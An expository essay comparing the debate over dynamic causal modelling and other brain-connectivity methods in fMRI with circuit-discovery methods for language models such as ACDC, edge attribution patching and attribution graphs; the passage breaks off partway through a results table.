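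DCM's defenders don't think the number of possible models matters much. In the discussion on Poldrack's blog, Allen cited Friston's view that researchers must justify the set of models they compare, because that set is the hypothesis they are testing. Most of the 4.3 billion models for four regions and one input are ones no neuroscientist would propose, and a study isn't worse for ignoring them.

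Yarkoni replied that theories are too loosely linked to models to determine which networks researchers should compare. Almost any definite theory of attention, for example, would fit a great many networks. He also thought that researchers had so many choices to make that nobody could easily tell a failed hypothesis from a mistake in the set-up. His objection holds for vaguer theories, but Allen's defence works when rival theories predict different networks, as when a signal enters at the back of the temporal lobe under one theory and at the front under another.

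The developers responded to the large number of possible models mainly by using families of models and model reduction, which scores many models from a single fit. Rosa and colleagues describe a shift from comparing a few biologically motivated models to comparing very large numbers of them in a more exploratory way. Allen said that it had previously been "incredibly frustrating" to estimate interesting models with more than two or three regions. In the comments under Poldrack's post, one of the developers of Granger causality mapping noted with some satisfaction that this was close to what his group had been saying for almost ten years.

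### Fitting every model

Aranyi and colleagues went further and fitted every model in a large set. They rewrote the DCM software to run three to eleven times as fast, and used recordings of ten people from the word-and-picture experiment that Zeidman and colleagues use as their teaching example. They fitted 65,536 models of the four frontal regions to each person's data. This took 12 days on 192 processor cores.

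Even this search depended on choices researchers had made beforehand. It covered 65,536 (2^16) models because the models differed in only 16 respects: eight connections between regions, and eight ways in which words or pictures could alter a region's connection to itself. Without those restrictions, four regions and the experiment's three inputs would allow 2^72 models. At the same speed, searching the table's 4.3 billion models for four regions and one input would take more than 2,000 years.

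Aranyi and colleagues had all the scores, so they could check how well faster search methods find the best model. A greedy search changes one connection at a time and stops when no change raises the evidence. A genetic algorithm mixes and mutates the best models found so far.

| Search method | Models fitted, on average | Shortfall from the best log evidence, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, removing and adding in turn | 77 | 13.8 |
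| Greedy, any single change | 118 | 11.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 202 | 10.6 |
| Genetic algorithm, guided by earlier estimates | 140 | 7.4 |

Researchers usually treat a difference of 3 as decisive, so these shortfalls are large, though they varied a lot between people and runs. The models the searches found typically differed from the best one in about four of the 16 respects.

Model reduction and separate fits also often disagreed about which model was best. SPM's own search relies on model reduction, and by those scores the models it chose were on average within 0.7 of the best. But when Aranyi and colleagues looked up the same models among the separate fits, those models scored on average 17 below the best. This is much less reassuring than the near-perfect agreement Rosa and colleagues had found on 128 models.

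It isn't clear whether to trust the scores from separate fits or those from model reduction. Separate fits can get stuck at different poor solutions, and model reduction assumes a normal posterior, which may not suit the equations for blood flow. The paper still recommends model reduction for group analyses.

Broad features of the network were easier to recover than exact connections. Aranyi and colleagues grouped models by whether words, pictures or both altered the network. The models found by the genetic algorithm, one of the greedy searches and SPM's search matched the winning group's pattern with 75% to 99% accuracy. Aranyi and colleagues recommend testing groups of models that correspond to hypotheses, and warn that the results of a search without a hypothesis are hard to interpret and to reproduce in other people.

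So researchers have partly answered the objection about combinatorial explosion. They can now compare thousands of models instead of a handful, but they still have to choose the regions and restrict the connections themselves. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) describes typical DCM studies as small and hypothesis-driven, and says that researchers rarely consider more than eight to ten regions.

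### A winner that explains very little

The sharpest disagreement was over how well a winning model has to fit the data. Poldrack read Friston's reply to Lohmann as saying that a model is acceptable even if it explains only 0.1% of the variance in the recording, so long as it beats the other candidates. He called this "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded". His group had given up on DCM soon after starting to use it because its models generally fitted the data poorly.

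Allen quoted the passage from the reply that he found most helpful. Its point is that if the recording is pure noise, a good model should treat all of it as noise, and should be preferred to a model that fits the noise. A model that fits the data poorly can therefore have more evidence than one that fits the data well.

A simple calculation supports the defenders. Suppose a recording has N independent time points, and the analysis estimates the noise level from the data. A model that explains a share R² of the variance then improves the log-likelihood by

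−(N/2) ln(1 − R²)

over a model that explains nothing. Take 1,000 time points of pure noise and a model with 20 useless parameters. By chance, these will explain about 2% of the variance, which improves the log-likelihood by 10.1. The Akaike criterion subtracts 1 for each parameter, or 20 in all. The useless model loses by about 10, as it should.

The same formula also shows why Poldrack was worried. Suppose that one real connection explains 1% of the variance in another recording of the same length. The log-likelihood improves by 5.0, and the penalty for one parameter leaves 4.0, which is above the usual threshold. The model with the connection has a probability of about 98%, although 99% of the variance remains unexplained. (Poldrack's figure of 0.1% would need about 8,000 time points to reach the threshold, more than most fMRI recordings have.)

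The 98% probability that the connection belongs in the model assumes that one of the two models is right, so it isn't the probability that the network diagram describes how the brain does the task. The unexplained 99% might be scanner noise, in which case the diagram could be complete, or it might come from regions and connections that neither model includes. Model evidence can't distinguish between these possibilities unless somebody adds a model with the missing parts.

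In practice, DCM users did care about fit. Allen had learned to check the variance explained every time, and to suspect a mistake or an unsuitable experiment if it was very low. He had heard that the best cases in fMRI typically reached 20% to 60%. His own experiment reached only 6% to 12%, probably because its events alternated quickly. Poldrack's group had also used fast designs. The 17% in Zeidman and colleagues' teaching example falls between these ranges. Allen conceded that Lohmann and colleagues "have a point here", because DCM users had tools for diagnosing a bad fit but no real guidelines on when to reject a model.

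Bielczyk and colleagues, who didn't take part in the dispute, recommend checking how much of the variance the winning model explains and adding a null model, in which every parameter of interest is zero. When the data are poor, the simplest candidate may win even if it fits badly, and a null model gives the others a baseline to beat. But beating it only shows that the data contain some effect of the kind being tested. Although the defenders were right about how to rank models, the critics were right that a ranking needs a separate check on fit. Nobody seems to have settled how good that fit must be.

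### Can the score reject a bad model?

In the comments under Poldrack's post, Yarkoni relied mainly on simulations by Lohmann and colleagues. By his account, DCM couldn't reliably tell families of plausible models from families of wildly implausible ones, and random models sometimes had better evidence. He understood Friston to be replying, in essence, that researchers are responsible for choosing sensible models. He argued that this didn't help if the method can't discriminate between the models they choose. Distinguishing two plausible networks should be harder than distinguishing a plausible network from an absurd one.

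Allen thought Lohmann and colleagues had the facts about model reduction wrong and misunderstood the purpose of model selection. Poldrack thought they had explained many of the problems well, and he called the reply to them "pretty much gobbledygook", using a word from its title.

DCM users normally treat all candidate models as equally probable beforehand, so biological plausibility doesn't affect the comparison unless they build it in. An implausible model can therefore win without any error in the mathematics. If users made an absurd model a thousand times less probable than its rival beforehand, its log evidence would have to be 6.9 higher for the two to end up equally probable. But if absurd models often win without this correction, the score must depend on something other than the true connections. Leaving those models out of the comparison would hide this problem, even from the researchers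 themselves.

Yarkoni proposed a test for any published result. Researchers would drop some regions, add others that had narrowly missed the threshold, redraw the regions' boundaries and vary the connections at random. The favoured model should clearly beat most of these alternatives, or the models that beat it should support the same interpretation. Allen agreed that such an analysis would be interesting, but he didn't think his regions were as arbitrary as Yarkoni suggested, because they fitted the earlier literature. He also thought 30 people was a reasonable sample.

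Razi and Friston later listed several of the criticisms, including that DCM can't falsify a model and that the model with the most evidence may not generalise. They wrote that these "stem from frequentist thinking" and disappear within a Bayesian framework. A frequentist test can reject a single model if the data would be very surprising under it, whereas a Bayesian comparison can reject a model only in favour of another. This difference explains why DCM works as it does, but doesn't help a researcher whose candidate models are all wrong. Bayesians can also check whether a fitted model predicts new data, as Yarkoni and another participant, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, wanted.

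Razi and Friston accepted some of the technical criticisms. Fits can get stuck at poor solutions, so results may be inconsistent between people. The fitting procedure can also understate the uncertainty in its estimates. Bielczyk and colleagues note that sampling methods would avoid getting stuck if they had unlimited samples, but they are much slower.

### No true model

Defenders of DCM often answered an objection by turning it into another model to compare. *Second waves, social distancing, and the spread of COVID-19 across the USA*, which applies DCM to an epidemic, states plainly that any shortcoming of a model "is just a statement of an alternative model". It also acknowledges that everything in a DCM study depends on which models the researchers evaluated.

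The argument over blood flow shows when this approach helps. Friston claimed in 2011 that any sufficiently flexible model of blood flow would do, because changing its form hardly affects the estimated connections. Daniel Handwerker reported on Poldrack's blog that in his own small analysis, a modest, plausible change in the signal's dip after its peak reversed the direction of influence that DCM estimated. Allen answered that anyone who doubts the standard model can substitute another and compare the evidence for each. He also said that DCM tolerates differences in lag of up to two seconds.

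Handwerker wasn't persuaded. He said that blood flow varies across the brain in ways that no existing model captured, and that the possibility of a better model doesn't make published results more reliable. He had a point, because being able to compare assumptions only protects a conclusion if researchers make the comparison and one of the alternatives is close to the truth.

When researchers test DCM on simulated data, they expect it to select the model that generated the data. In *There's no such thing as a 'true' model*, Litvak, Jafarian and colleagues (2019), including Friston, used models of electrical brain recordings and found that DCM may select a more complicated model. The selected model could have many altered connections even if the simulated task altered only a few.

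They attribute this to the complexity penalty, which behaves like a weighted sum of squares. Suppose changing either of two connections would have the same effect on the data. Changing one by 0.4 adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the penalty, while changing both by 0.2 adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Spreading the change over both connections therefore gives a better score.

DCM users usually want to know which connections a task alters. In a simulation that question has a definite answer, and if the score favours the denser model, the answer is wrong. Allen had a similar complaint about many early DCM papers, whose result was always "that everything connected to everything". The denser model may still be acceptable to someone who only wants a good account of the data, since all models of the brain simplify and it makes sense to call them better or worse rather than true or false.

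### What would count as validation?

The defenders' main evidence was that DCM gives similar results when researchers repeat a study. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* compared 48 models using scans of healthy people on two days, and the same model was the most likely both times. A different model did best for people with Parkinson's disease who had stopped taking their medication. This consistency suggests that the method detects something real about the brain, since random errors would be unlikely to produce it. But a method with a systematic bias would also give consistent results, so the study can't show that the most likely model is correct.

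Poldrack said he would be more convinced by external validation, such as evidence that the estimated connection strengths were heritable or that they predicted behaviour or electrical recordings. Rajeev Raizada asked for a single new insight from DCM or Granger methods that a different technique had later confirmed. Allen pointed to recent papers by Rosalyn Moran. Raizada found one in which raising levels of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, strengthened the electrical response to unexpected sounds. But a 2001 study had already shown that lowering acetylcholine weakens this response, so he wasn't sure that DCM had added much.

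Yarkoni objected to the timing as well as the evidence. He said that simulations like those of Lohmann and colleagues should come before a method is widely used, not several years later. Kriegeskorte suggested a competition in which several groups would analyse simulated recordings without knowing the network behind them. Poldrack liked the idea but warned that much would depend on how the organisers simulated the data. Kriegeskorte agreed, because each method might win when the simulation shared its assumptions.

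## Do brain connectivity methods recover known networks?

Before Kriegeskorte suggested a competition on simulated recordings, a group led by Stephen Smith at Oxford had run a large comparison of this kind, although it applied all the methods itself. *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011) tested connectivity methods on recordings simulated from networks the group had built, so the group could check the results against the actual networks. Other researchers have since tested DCM on simulated data and on living brains.

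### The Oxford simulations

Smith's group designed small, sparse networks, simulated the neural activity in each region, and converted it into the BOLD signals that a scanner would record. They then checked whether each method could recover the network from the signals alone. The public dataset, the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, contains 28 simulations, each with 50 artificial subjects. The simulations differ in their networks, their experimental protocols and the problems that the group added to the data.

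Several methods were good at finding which regions had a connection, provided the recordings were good. One of the best was partial correlation, which measures how strongly two regions correlate once the other regions have been taken into account. For three regions, the partial correlation between 1 and 3 is

(r₁₃ − r₁₂ r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

In the earlier example of a chain, neighbouring regions correlate at 0.6 and the two ends at 0.36. The numerator is then 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so partial correlation correctly shows no direct connection between the ends. But if regions 1 and 3 are independent and both drive region 2, each correlating with it at 0.6, their partial correlation is −0.36/0.64 = −0.56, which wrongly suggests a strong direct connection.

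Partial correlation can't show the direction of a connection, because its formula is the same in both directions. Smith's group found that, with any method, direction was harder to recover than the existence of a connection. Patel's τ, which compares how often each region is active when the other one is, was the most successful. Methods that rely on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly.

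Badly drawn regions did the most striking damage. If the boundary of region 3 in the same chain is slightly off, so that its recorded signal is 80% region 3 and 20% region 1, the partial correlation between the ends rises from 0 to 0.24. Chance alone would typically produce about 0.07 in a recording with 200 independent time points, so a researcher would confidently report a false connection. Smith's group advises great caution about any result based on regions taken from an anatomical atlas.

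### Can better methods find the direction?

Joseph Ramsey and colleagues replied that the Oxford data contained more information about the direction of connections than the first analysis extracted. They recovered most of the directions by pooling recordings from many simulated people. Mumford and Ramsey (2014), in *Bayesian networks for fMRI*, add that one step in preparing the Oxford data had put some methods at a disadvantage, and that newer methods overcame the earlier failures. Ramsey helped develop some of these methods, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the criticism of the original test using the public data.

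The methods that Mumford and Ramsey recommend rely on signals that aren't normally distributed. Suppose that A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that B is A plus an independent variable with the same distribution. If we predict B from A, the error is equally large whatever A is. If we predict A from B, the best guess is B/2, which is exactly right when B is 0 or 2 and off by a half when B is 1. The size of this error depends on B, so we can tell that B isn't the cause. If the signals were normally distributed and the connection linear, both directions would fit equally well.

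In a discussion that Poldrack published, Yarkoni questioned Ramsey's simulations because the researchers already knew which 11 regions belonged in the network, whereas in a real study they would have to guess. He also thought that counting wrong arrows understates the problem, because even if only three out of 60 are wrong, one of them might reverse the influence that a whole theory is about. If each arrow has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only a 77% chance that all five arrows a theory needs are right.

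### A test that assumes DCM is right

The Oxford simulator used DCM's forward model, the equations that generate a BOLD signal from a network, but DCM wasn't among the methods tested. The results therefore show how well other methods work if DCM's account of neurons and blood flow is correct. They don't test that account or DCM's ability to recover a network.

Smith, Chen and colleagues (2013), a separate group from the Oxford one, argued in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* that this made the comparison unfair. The definition of a connection differs between methods. If a simulation doesn't contain the kind of interaction a method is designed to detect, showing that the method fails to find it is trivial.

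They ran their own test, using data generated from an equation compatible with three methods: a version of DCM, a method that predicts each signal from past signals, and a switching model, whose connections change with the task. All three identified connections better than chance. The switching model was the most accurate in every comparison, but it was the group's own method, and Kriegeskorte had worried about this kind of result.

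Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing on the identifiability*, used the same forward model to study what makes networks hard to tell apart. They simulated a network of four regions and two altered versions, one with a single connection reversed and one with a connection replaced by two weaker ones from different regions. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each version from the six correlations between the regions. Slow blood flow reduced the classifier's accuracy only a little. Slow background fluctuations in neural activity, which the group used to imitate mixed signals, reduced it much more. So for methods that ignore timing, defining the regions accurately may matter more than correcting for blood flow.

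### Testing DCM on its own data

Penny's simulations of the speech regions also show how reliably free energy identifies the model that generated the data. His two models differed only in that intelligible speech could alter one connection in the larger model but not in the smaller one. He chose similar models to make the test hard, and simulated 50 recordings at each of several noise levels.

When the larger model had generated the data, free energy identified it, but AIC and BIC did not, even with little noise. When the smaller model had generated the data, free energy typically favoured it, but the lead in log evidence reached the usual threshold of 3 only at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, where the signal makes up about 99% of the variance. In the real recording on which Penny based the simulations, the ratio was 0.2, so the signal made up about 4% of the variance. There the two models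 differed by 0.11 in log evidence, which gives the better one a probability of 53%.

The conditions also favoured free energy because Penny drew the strengths of the altered connections from the same prior he used to score the models, except that he made them all positive. Real brains may not follow that prior. His results therefore don't suggest that free energy can tell similar networks apart in an ordinary scan. For such cases, he recommends comparing families of models and looking for consistent differences across a group.

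Researchers who want to know how strong a connection is also need accurate error bars. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* tests this with a simplified DCM that assumes the same fixed blood response in every region. The method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to draw thousands of samples from the posterior, rather than assuming that the posterior is normal. With the right model, its intervals contained 97% of the true values in a two-region network and 98% in a six-region one.

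A second set of simulations compares the new method with standard DCM in the SPM software. It tests each method on data generated from its own blood-flow model and from the other's, with 50 recordings of a two-region network in each condition.

| Method | Blood-flow model | True values inside the 95% intervals | Squared error of the predicted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Right | 96–97% | about 0.006 |
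| New method | Wrong | 64–75% | 0.036 |
| Standard DCM | Right | 70–72% | 0.0019 |
| Standard DCM | Wrong | 36–49% | 0.0021 |

(The lower figures for the wrong model come from simulations with a second mismatch, in how the two methods represent changes to a region's connection to itself.)

Standard DCM was overconfident even when every assumption was correct. It still got the sign of every connection right on average, and many of its intervals only narrowly missed the true value. Perhaps more worrying, standard DCM with the wrong blood-flow model (last column) predicted the signal almost as accurately as with the right one, yet far fewer of its intervals contained the true value. Its flexible blood-flow parameters could compensate for the mismatch. A researcher who checked only the fit, as Allen had learned to do, would have had no warning that the intervals had become less reliable.

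These simulations also set an easier task than real research does. Both methods started with the correct set of connections and had only to estimate their strengths. The signal made up at least 74% of the variance, more than in the best fMRI cases Allen had heard of.

### When blood flow looks like causation

In a real brain, nobody knows the right blood-flow model for each region. The delay between neural activity and the BOLD response varies by up to several seconds across the brain, and considerably even between neighbouring voxels, according to *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing*. In the discussion on Poldrack's blog, the neuroimager Peter Bandettini put delays due to veins at 1 to 4 seconds and those due to neurons at less than 0.3 seconds.

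Suppose region A drives region B after 50 milliseconds, the delay in the Oxford simulations, and each region's blood delay varies independently with a standard deviation of half a second. The difference between the two blood delays then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds, so A's signal will come first only 53% of the time. Scanning the same person for longer won't help, because the blood delays stay much the same, and the researcher will only become more confident in the order they produce, even if it's wrong.

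Bielczyk and colleagues found that sampling the brain faster doesn't make the lag between two regions' signals a better guide to which region drives the other. They simulated one region driving another and tried 60,000 different blood responses in the second region. Differences in blood delay limited how often the lag gave the right direction, and the limit was the same whether they sampled every 0.1 seconds or every 0.7.

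Some researchers hoped that very large datasets would make lag-based methods work, partly because these methods had done better in the Oxford simulations with hour-long recordings than with short ones. Webb, Ferguson and colleagues tried this with scans of 1,240 people in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* (2013). They calculated Granger causality in both directions for about 1.9 million pairs of regions, separately in each half of the sample.

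The two halves agreed closely, and the same pattern appeared in one man scanned 100 times and in people doing seven different tasks. But the pattern followed the blood supply, with apparent causes clustered where the main arteries enter the brain and apparent effects near the large veins and at the brain's outer edge. The most likely explanation is that slow fluctuations travel with the blood and reach some regions before others. Webb and colleagues consider this a separate problem from regional differences in the blood response. DCM doesn't obviously solve it, because its equations model each region's blood response separately and don't include fluctuations travelling from one region's vessels to the next.

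Granger causality still has defenders. *Multivariate Granger causality unveils directed parietal to prefrontal cortex connectivity* cites evidence that the method is robust to differences in the blood response, and reports that nearly all the connections of interest the method detected in simulations were real. Some robustness is to be expected, because one region's past signal can help predict another's even if the second region's signal peaks first. However, Webb and colleagues note that slow sampling and measurement noise, both common in ordinary fMRI, can still produce wrong answers.

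Allowing for blood flow in the model helps only if the allowance is roughly right, as Handwerker's reversal of DCM's estimated direction illustrates.

### Rats with epilepsy

The clearest success for DCM comes from an animal experiment. In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) studied a strain of rats that have frequent absence seizures, which interrupt behaviour for about 20 seconds. Earlier recordings from inside the brain had shown that the seizures start in the part of the sensory cortex that serves the area around the mouth. The group scanned six rats during seizures to test whether fMRI could identify this area as the driver, rather than the thalamus or the striatum, which are both deep in the brain.

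Granger causality on the raw signals wrongly identified the striatum as the driver. The true driver, the sensory cortex, seemed to lag behind because its blood response was unusually slow, lasting about 21 seconds at half its height, compared with 7 in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. DCM correctly identified the sensory cortex, as did Granger causality when the group applied it to estimates of the underlying neural activity.

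The group then recorded electrical activity from all three regions in five rats. On average, the first spike of each discharge appeared in the sensory cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum. In one rat, however, the thalamus was 2.2 milliseconds ahead of the sensory cortex. A separate analysis of how the regions synchronised also identified the sensory cortex as the driver.

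In two of the six rats, the single best DCM model wrongly had the striatum as the driver, though in one of them its lead was below the usual threshold. The error disappeared in both rats when the researchers pooled all the models with the same driver, which supports the advice to compare families of models rather than single models.

This is good evidence that modelling blood flow can correct a serious error. But the task was much easier than most uses of DCM. Seizures produce huge signals, the group already had good reasons to choose these three regions, and it asked only which one drove the others. The electrical recordings showed no consistent direction between the striatum and the thalamus, so they couldn't confirm the rest of the network. Switching on selected neurons with light during a scan (optogenetics) would be a stronger test, because researchers would control where the activity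 begins.

### Disturbing the human brain

In people, researchers can test a connectivity model by temporarily disrupting one of the brain regions it includes. Nee and D'Esposito (2017) did this in *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control*, using magnetic pulses that make a patch of cortex less excitable. They had earlier used DCM to model how areas along the side of the frontal lobe work together, and the model implied that disrupting different areas would impair different abilities.

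They stimulated 24 people in four sessions each, at the back, middle and front of this part of the brain and at a control site. The task involved letters or locations. Sometimes people had to switch to a new rule, and sometimes they had to remember their place in a sequence for later. The main predictions held:

- Stimulating the back made people worse at the spatial task relative to the verbal one.
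- Stimulating the middle slowed people when they had to apply a new rule to verbal material.
- Stimulating the front caused more errors when people had to remember their place.

Brain activity alone wouldn't have predicted all of this. The middle area had responded to verbal material and to new rules, but its response to the two combined was no stronger than expected. Yet stimulation impaired performance specifically when the two were combined.

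Stimulating the back area also caused errors when people had to remember their place, which contradicted the model. Nee and D'Esposito had not considered that this area might influence others during this part of the task, because its activity didn't rise then. They reanalyzed the scans to compare models with and without such an influence. The comparison favored a family of models in which the back area affects an area further forward, with an exceedance probability of 0.9992.

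The original hypothesis space had left out a better model, which the researchers discovered only by using the magnetic pulses. But the revised model has weaker support than the original predictions, because the researchers built it after seeing the result it explains. When they compared it with eight further alternatives, its exceedance probability was 0.81 in the earlier sample and only 0.52 in the new one.

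The behavioural evidence is also fairly weak. People answered about 95% of trials correctly, which left little room to measure differences, and each predicted effect appeared in either errors or speed but not both. Many different networks could predict the same impairment. Even so, the model's predictions were testable, and one of them failed.

### Repeatable isn't the same as correct

Repeatability is easier to test than recovery, because it needs only a second scan. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* tested it by scanning 15 healthy older people twice, weeks apart. Of the 48 models compared, the same one won on both days, and the models' log evidences on the two days had a rank correlation of 0.96.

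That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 48 models were very unlikely, and consistently rejecting poor models is enough to produce a high correlation. On both days, the best model's lead over the second-best was too small to count even as positive evidence. These two models differed only in whether choosing an action altered a connection in both directions or just one.

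The winning model's connection strengths were much less stable. Across the 15 people, a connection's strength on one day explained at most 13% of the variation in its strength on the other. Four of the ten connections between regions each switched between positive and negative influence in four or five people. The main change that the task made to a connection had the same sign on both days in 11 of the 15 people. If the signs were random, 11 or more people would match about 6% of the time.

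Connections may be able to substitute for each other, which would explain why the ranking is stable when the strengths aren't. If the data depend only on the sum of two strengths, then 0.4 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.1 and 0.4, and the model gets the same score either way. The researchers found small, consistent trade-offs between parameters, but the connections with the largest trade-offs weren't the least repeatable, so this explanation remains uncertain. An earlier study by Schuyler and colleagues found excellent repeatability, but with simpler networks of two or three regions and only five minutes between scans.

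A later test used electrical recordings, which DCM can also model. Litvak, Garrido and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Bayes for Group (DCM) Studies*, split 11 people's responses to unexpected sounds into odd and even trials. They analysed each half with two models of how neurons behave, and fitted each model both to the group's average response and to each person separately. Correlations between the connection estimates from the two fitting methods ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. The same connection changed most in all four combinations of data and neural model. This is encouraging for the largest effect in a study, although both halves came from the same people on the same day.

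The 2026 MCMC study reanalyses data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, for a task in which 100 people watched shapes that moved at random or seemed to interact. The new method's estimates were largely consistent across two sessions and both sides of the brain, and they mostly matched those from standard DCM. But the new method estimated that moving shapes directly suppress activity in a region involved in social understanding, while standard DCM estimated that they increase it. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. A 2014 study of the same task, using a more elaborate version of DCM, had found a small suppressing effect. At least one of these methods must be wrong about the sign, and scanning another hundred people wouldn't show which.

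## Do circuit studies consider too few hypotheses?

DCM users choose which networks to compare, and critics objected that even thousands of candidates are a tiny fraction of the possible networks. Circuit researchers instead start with every connection in the model and discard the ones that don't matter for the task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and any subset of them could in principle be the circuit, which makes 2^32,491 candidates. No method scores all these subsets, but the common ones do score every edge.

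So the complaint about short lists doesn't apply to the edges. Researchers can still limit the possible answers by how they define the task, write the prompts and divide up the model, and by which explanations they consider after finding a circuit.

### Scoring every edge

To find a circuit by hand, researchers write prompts in pairs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet", which takes a verb like "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which takes "is". Researchers then test one edge at a time with resampling ablation, also called activation patching. While the model reads the first prompt, they replace the edge's signal with the one from the second and measure how far the preference for "are" falls. They work backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object circuit.

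Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm they named ACDC:

1. Start with the whole graph and go to the component nearest the output.
2. Replace the signal on one incoming edge with its value from the second prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from the original ones, using the KL divergence.
4. If removing this edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
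5. Do the same for the other incoming edges, then for the next component, until the search reaches the input.

In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC is a greedy search, so its result can depend on the order in which it tries the edges. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. If ACDC tries A first, removing it does no harm, so ACDC removes A and then has to keep B. In the opposite order, it keeps A instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected their results.

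ACDC also has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating the effect of each replacement, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). The score for an edge from component u to component v is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u is u's signal on the first prompt and z′_u is its signal on the second. L is a loss, which is low when the model does the task well, and the gradient ∇_v L is how fast the loss changes as v's input changes. Two forward runs and one backward run give the scores for all edges, and researchers keep the edges with the largest scores. In a small test model, these estimates matched the true effects of patching only loosely (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched circuits that researchers had earlier found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

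EAP fails where the gradient is flat. Take an invented loss, L = −min(z, 1), for a signal z that is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Replacing the signal raises the loss by 1, but the gradient at z = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. With five steps, at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, and multiplying by the change in signal, −2, gives 0.8, which is close to the true effect. (The real method blends the two prompts' inputs rather than the signal on the edge.)

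Both versions of EAP score each edge separately, so they may give low scores to two edges that can substitute for each other and then drop both. Hanna and colleagues accept that scoring edges separately may be less accurate than a step-by-step search like ACDC.

### Graphs of learned features

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit built from them is hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate those layers. The transcoder contains millions of features, but only a small number are active at once. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as the word "digital".

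For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph that connects the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a_s × w

where a_s is how active s is and w is the weight between the two features on that prompt. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Extra nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. These are important, because without such corrections the largest transcoder for their small test model led to the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

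Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features even before pruning. After pruning, people usually label the features and group similar ones. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping, but it groups features without considering where in the prompt they are active or how they influence each other.

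Attribution graphs also leave out any explanation of why a model moves information between words, however many features a researcher includes. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns to make the edge strengths add up, so a graph can show only what information moved. They asked a model to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active on option B, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

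Some researchers do without interventions so that searches over features are computationally feasible. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record the activity of a model's features and use regression to find which earlier features best predict each later one. This is closer to what neuroimagers do with an undisturbed brain. Yin and colleagues say their method recovers a skeleton of dependencies rather than the causal effect of each edge.

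### Units and contrasts

The choice of units can change the apparent mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of transcoder. When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. With a transcoder whose features can write to many layers, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

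The choice of prompt pairs matters just as much. If an edge carries the same signal on both prompts, then z′_u − z_u is zero and so is the edge's score. Comparing "keys" with "key" therefore finds edges that carry whether the noun is singular or plural, but not edges that only signal that a verb is coming. The resulting circuit covers only how the model handles the difference between the prompts, which may be much less than the whole task.

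In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that the circuits they identified for reciting training data in a small model depended on which pairs of texts they compared. For the first set of pairs, they took texts where the next word would decide whether the model started reciting, and matched them with similar texts it had not memorised. For the second, they followed the same opening with either the memorised word or the word the model preferred. Circuits from the first set could both start a recitation and keep it going, while circuits from the second could only keep it going. If a paper didn't explain the contrast it used, readers could take either kind for "the memorisation circuit".

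Researchers also decide how large a circuit may be. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance. Lasy and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 85%. The choice of ablation and metric also affects the score.

### One circuit for two tasks

The search methods average each edge's score over all the prompts and return one circuit, so they assume the model handles every prompt the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model far larger than GPT-2 Small. One task was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt states which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them.

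| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
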